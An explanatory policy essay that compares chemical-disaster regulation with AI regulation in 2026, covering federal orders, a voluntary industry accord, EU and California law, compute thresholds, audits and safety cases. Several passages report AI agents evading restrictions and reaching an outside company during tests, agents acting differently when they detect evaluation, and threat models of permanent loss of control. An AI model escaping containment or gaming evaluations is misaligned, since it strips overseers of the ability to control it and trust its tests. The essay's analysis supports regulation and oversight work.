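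President Trump's main objection to early rules is that they could hold back American AI. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an AI order because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported that June. In October he set up a task force and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. One of the task force's aims is to prevent too much regulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

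Early rules can miss their target, but waiting for a disaster does not prevent this. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of a self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the restrictions held back light motor cars until 1896. In the United States, the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded in April 1838 and killed about 150 people, and Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe but did not define "safe". Inspectors applied different standards, boats kept exploding, and Congress had to write a much more detailed law in 1852.

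The kind of rule a government can justify depends on how much it knows about the hazard at the time. If it knows only that something is dangerous, it can reasonably demand information and testing, but it needs to know more before it can choose a particular safeguard.

### What do people know about the two AI hazards?

Before Seveso and Bhopal, people could know that a substance was dangerous, that the reaction could run away, that a particular plant was vulnerable, or how many people a release could hurt. The table applies the same four kinds of knowledge to AI.

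| Knowledge | Help with cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do something dangerous | Observed. AI agents have broken into a company's computers. | Observed. Systems have evaded restrictions in tests and, in July 2026, reached an outside company. |
| The harm can grow into a catastrophe | Partly observed. WannaCry, a self-spreading program that owed nothing to modern AI, disrupted hospitals across England in 2017. That AI will make such attacks much worse is an argument. | Argument. No AI system is known to have escaped human control for good. |
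| A particular company or system is vulnerable | Some weaknesses are known to the companies and agencies concerned, and seldom to the public. | California alleges that OpenAI knew its test environment was flawed. No court has ruled on this. |
| How many people it could hurt | Argument, with past attacks as a rough guide. | Argument. Estimates run from no one to everyone. |

The case for taking cyberattacks seriously depends less on theory, because attackers, targets and damage already exist. AI changes how many people can attack and how fast. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a less constrained version of the model it later released as Fable, and gave it to only a few organisations because it was so good at finding flaws in software. It is still uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, since a company can use the same system to find and repair its own flaws.

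Loss of control needs a longer chain of reasoning. Developers train AI agents to achieve goals, and people can already see that agents sometimes work around restrictions that stand in their way. Russell argues that a sufficiently capable system would achieve its objectives whatever people wanted, and he calls the point when this happens the loss-of-control transition. Developers would pass an earlier point, much harder to notice, when the time left before that transition became shorter than the time they needed to learn how to control such systems. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that most people he talks to think developers have already passed this earlier point.

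No one has measured either length of time, so this is a judgement. The estimates of extinction risk that Russell attributes to company heads, which range from 10 to 50 per cent, are also judgements. An engineer could have roughly estimated the danger at Bhopal from the tonnes in the tank, the behaviour of the gas and the number of people living nearby, but nobody has a comparable method for an AI system that does not exist yet.

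An argument can still justify action, as Union Carbide's internal warning about the tanks at Institute did. But the company's safety staff were reasoning from well-tested chemistry. People who warn of losing control of AI have to predict the behaviour of much more capable systems from that of today's, and they may overestimate or underestimate the danger.

Another difference is that AI executives discuss the danger of their own products in public, whereas Givaudan and Union Carbide told their neighbours almost nothing. But outsiders know much less about the weaknesses of particular AI companies. California says in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

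### Have the rules waited so far?

The EU passed a binding AI law without waiting for a disaster. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose AI models during the negotiations, which became more urgent when OpenAI's popular chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022, drew attention to these models. Since August 2025, the makers of the most capable models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

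In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to assess the risk of catastrophe and be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

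California's 2025 law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. It covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. California legislated on loss of control while the worst outcome was still hypothetical. But legislators passed the duty to disclose before the stronger duties on prevention, as they did in the American response to Bhopal.

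The federal government has changed course more than once, and no disaster explains the changes. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he abolished President Biden's system of safety review. In June 2026 he signed an order that revived safety review as a voluntary arrangement. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to examine a model before its release, but the final order cut this to 30 after industry objected, according to PPC Land. The abilities of the AI model Mythos had helped to change minds. In May the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called the model "a wakeup call" in a statement published in *White House working group on AI* (Hardin, 2026).

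The Hugging Face break-in came a month after that order. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

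The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since accepted:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
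| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and check that the company is keeping its commitments |

The auditors have no binding deadline. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

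The White House was already working on AI safety in May, before the break-in, much as British inspectors were worried about major hazards before Flixborough. So although the accord followed the break-in within three months, the break-in may not have prompted it. Drafts from June or early July would show whether officials already had audits and board reviews in mind. Without those drafts, we can conclude only that the break-in probably made voluntary commitments easier to obtain.

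California's lawsuit is a more direct response. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The suit alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and misled the public (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singles it out for a problem found at every major AI company.

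The state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the return of money obtained unlawfully and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger figure. Even so, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to safety than the fine.

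Rules therefore need not wait for a catastrophe, but neither the EU nor the United States yet has a general law that makes a developer convince an authority that a powerful model is safe before training or releasing it. Two of the explanations for slow chemical regulation fit that gap well: the cost would fall on a few large companies, and governments fear losing ground to rivals. According to Russell, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does.

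### Tonnes and training compute

European law uses the quantity of dangerous substances at a chemical site to decide which sites need the most control. The AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

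A common rule of thumb estimates the figure for a language model:

training compute = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words in its training text. Training a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

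Both kinds of threshold are easy to check and only roughly related to danger. But the tonnage of a chemical held at a plant limits how much the plant can release, whereas the amount of computation used to train a model doesn't limit the harm it can do. A smaller model trained specifically to find software flaws could be more dangerous than a large one used to translate documents, yet fall outside the law.

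Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. Forty-one tonnes of methyl isocyanate are as poisonous now as they were in 1984, but the price of a given amount of computation and the abilities it can produce change from year to year. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected that the cost of a 10²⁶-operation model would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, which would bring many more developers over the threshold. Better training methods have the opposite effect. If they halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with an eighth of the computation (1.25 × 10²⁵ operations) and fall outside the Californian law.

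The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users. These grounds resemble the broad hazard categories that replaced most of the named chemicals in Seveso II. The remedy depends on being able to measure the abilities that matter.

### Safety reports and safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It serves much the same purpose as the safety report of a large chemical site. An AI developer can argue that its model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. Similarly, a chemical company can argue that it holds too little of a substance to hurt the neighbours, that a scrubber would catch a release, or that the reaction will stay stable.

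The argument that a model is incapable of causing serious harm is the easiest to test, but it will be the first to fail as models improve. After that, the developer has to rely on safeguards or on the model's behaviour, and it is hard to prove that either is reliable. An inspector with the right figures could have calculated that Bhopal's scrubber was too small, but no similar calculation shows whether a set of safeguards will be adequate for a new model.

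Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Singapore conference that the "evaluation basis is thin". Test scores do not always predict how a system behaves in ordinary use, and agents may behave differently when they detect a test. At the same conference, Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University said that an agent can take thousands of steps over 20 or 30 hours, in surroundings that change as it works. A chemist heating a sample can miss a slow reaction, as Gustin argued about the Seveso mixture, but the sample does not behave differently because it is being tested.

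Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that no one can do a proper failure analysis of an AI system, because developers grow these systems through training rather than designing their parts. They contrast this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, after which engineers could identify the probable faults and rebuild the spacecraft. They seem right about what happens inside a model, but investigators can still reconstruct what agents did, which accounts they used and who failed to notice. Those findings are enough to improve a test environment.

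Russell wants developers to carry the burden of proof, as operators do under the Seveso law. Neither the AI Act nor California's law goes that far. Developers who follow the EU's voluntary code of practice send officials a report on a model's risks around the time of its release. They do not have to wait for the officials' conclusions, whereas the operator of a new upper-tier chemical site must wait for the authority's.

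### Counting AI incidents

The EU published 86 major accidents and near misses at Seveso sites in its accident database over four years, while California attributes more than 80 incidents to OpenAI alone. These figures suggest that AI companies, if they share their early failures, have far more of them to learn from than chemical firms do. The figures don't show which industry is more dangerous, because losing control of an agent during a test is closer to a near miss than to a major accident.

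AI companies currently share incident reports unevenly. Both the AI Act and the Californian law require companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but each company has to decide whether an event is serious enough, and companies can set different thresholds. According to Computer Weekly, Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI said in Singapore that incident reports remain hard to compare without common standards. Chemical regulators have the same trouble comparing Europe with the United States.

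A useful count of incidents would also need a denominator, such as the number of tests, because eighty incidents in a thousand tests is a much higher rate than eighty in a million. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that does not, so regulators who punish high counts will discourage monitoring. A definition based on what the agent did, such as reaching a computer outside its permitted area, would be harder to manipulate than one based on the harm that followed.

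More data would not settle how likely an AI catastrophe is. A low rate of small AI failures might be as poor a guide to catastrophe as a low rate of everyday injuries is at a chemical plant. Small failures are informative only if they have the same causes as a large one, as is plausible when an agent evades its restrictions in a test but not when a chatbot gives a wrong date.

### Audits and the power to stop

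Seveso inspectors work for the state, but the companies in the White House accord will hire their own auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that a serious audit would require auditors to see confidential material such as training records and the models' internal workings, interview staff, and examine how the whole company makes safety decisions. It would also require a separate body to check the auditors, and new ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies they judge.

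The paper defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second gives auditors more access and is the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An auditor hired under the accord this December will therefore be unable to rule out that the company is hiding something important. Indian inspectors at the Sigachi plant recorded safeguards that did not exist, even though any visitor could have seen whether there was an alarm.

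AI systems may also change too quickly for Seveso's review schedule. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose automatic monitoring, with a new review after each major release or serious incident. Seveso operators also review their safety reports after an accident, but otherwise have five years between reviews. On that timetable, an AI company could replace its models several times between reviews.

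Inspectors also need the power to act on what they find. Seveso authorities can close a dangerous site, but the auditors in the White House accord will have no such power. The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The American government also acted very quickly against Fable, but it used an export-control tool, which cut off customers no one had meant to exclude.

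Some proposals would let a government block the training of a model it considered too dangerous. The nearest chemical equivalent is the official check on a new site's safety report before the site opens. Unlike withdrawing a product, blocking training would prevent harm during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. But officials would have to decide before the model could be tested, based on forecasts from earlier models and the developer's plans for containing the new one, so they would sometimes stop harmless projects and approve dangerous ones. A government could reduce both errors by allowing training in stages, with tests between them.

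### Where the comparison with chemical plants fails

Methyl isocyanate in a tank stays there unless it leaks, and neighbours can find out where the tank is. The Seveso law can reduce the danger by making the company store less of the chemical or by keeping homes away from the plant. A trained AI model is a computer file. At two bytes per parameter, a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters would take up 800 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the file without removing the original, and a developer that has published a model cannot recall every copy. Limiting the number of copies would therefore do little once a model had been stolen or published.

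AI has no equivalent of the site boundary either. Gas from the Bhopal plant harmed people downwind, so planners could in principle have drawn the danger zone on a map. An AI agent can reach any computer connected to the internet. It may run in one country, on hardware owned by a company in a second, and cause harm in a third. Europe's treaty on cross-border accidents has countries identify plants close enough to harm a neighbour, but distance does not indicate which country an AI agent might affect.

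Deliberate misuse also changes the calculation of risk. Suppose that a plant has two independent safeguards, each of which fails once in every hundred emergencies. Both should fail together about once in 10,000. Now suppose that an AI model's safeguards let through one harmful request in 10,000. Someone who can make 10,000 independent attempts has this chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 = about 63 per cent

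A real attacker may do better, because people learn from failed attempts and share methods that work. Chemical regulators worry about sabotage too, and Congress restricted access to worst-case reports for that reason, but most of the regulators' methods assume that equipment fails by accident. Computer security is therefore a closer model for AI misuse than process safety is.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful despite such differences, because it can teach us that a successful policy would fail in a new field. This is a fair reason to compare the chemical and AI industries. The duty to analyse a hazard before an accident applies quite well to AI. Safety distances do not apply at all, and thresholds apply only if someone keeps revising them.

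The chemical history is hardest to apply to an AI disaster from which society could not recover. Bhopal killed thousands of people, but India still had a parliament, courts and engineers who could study what had gone wrong. Every disaster that led to a chemical law left a working government to pass it. If people permanently lost control of AI, as Russell and others fear, they might not be able to pass a law afterwards. The chemical record contains no case of that kind, so we cannot use it to estimate how likely one is. It also gives no reason to expect a smaller disaster to come first.
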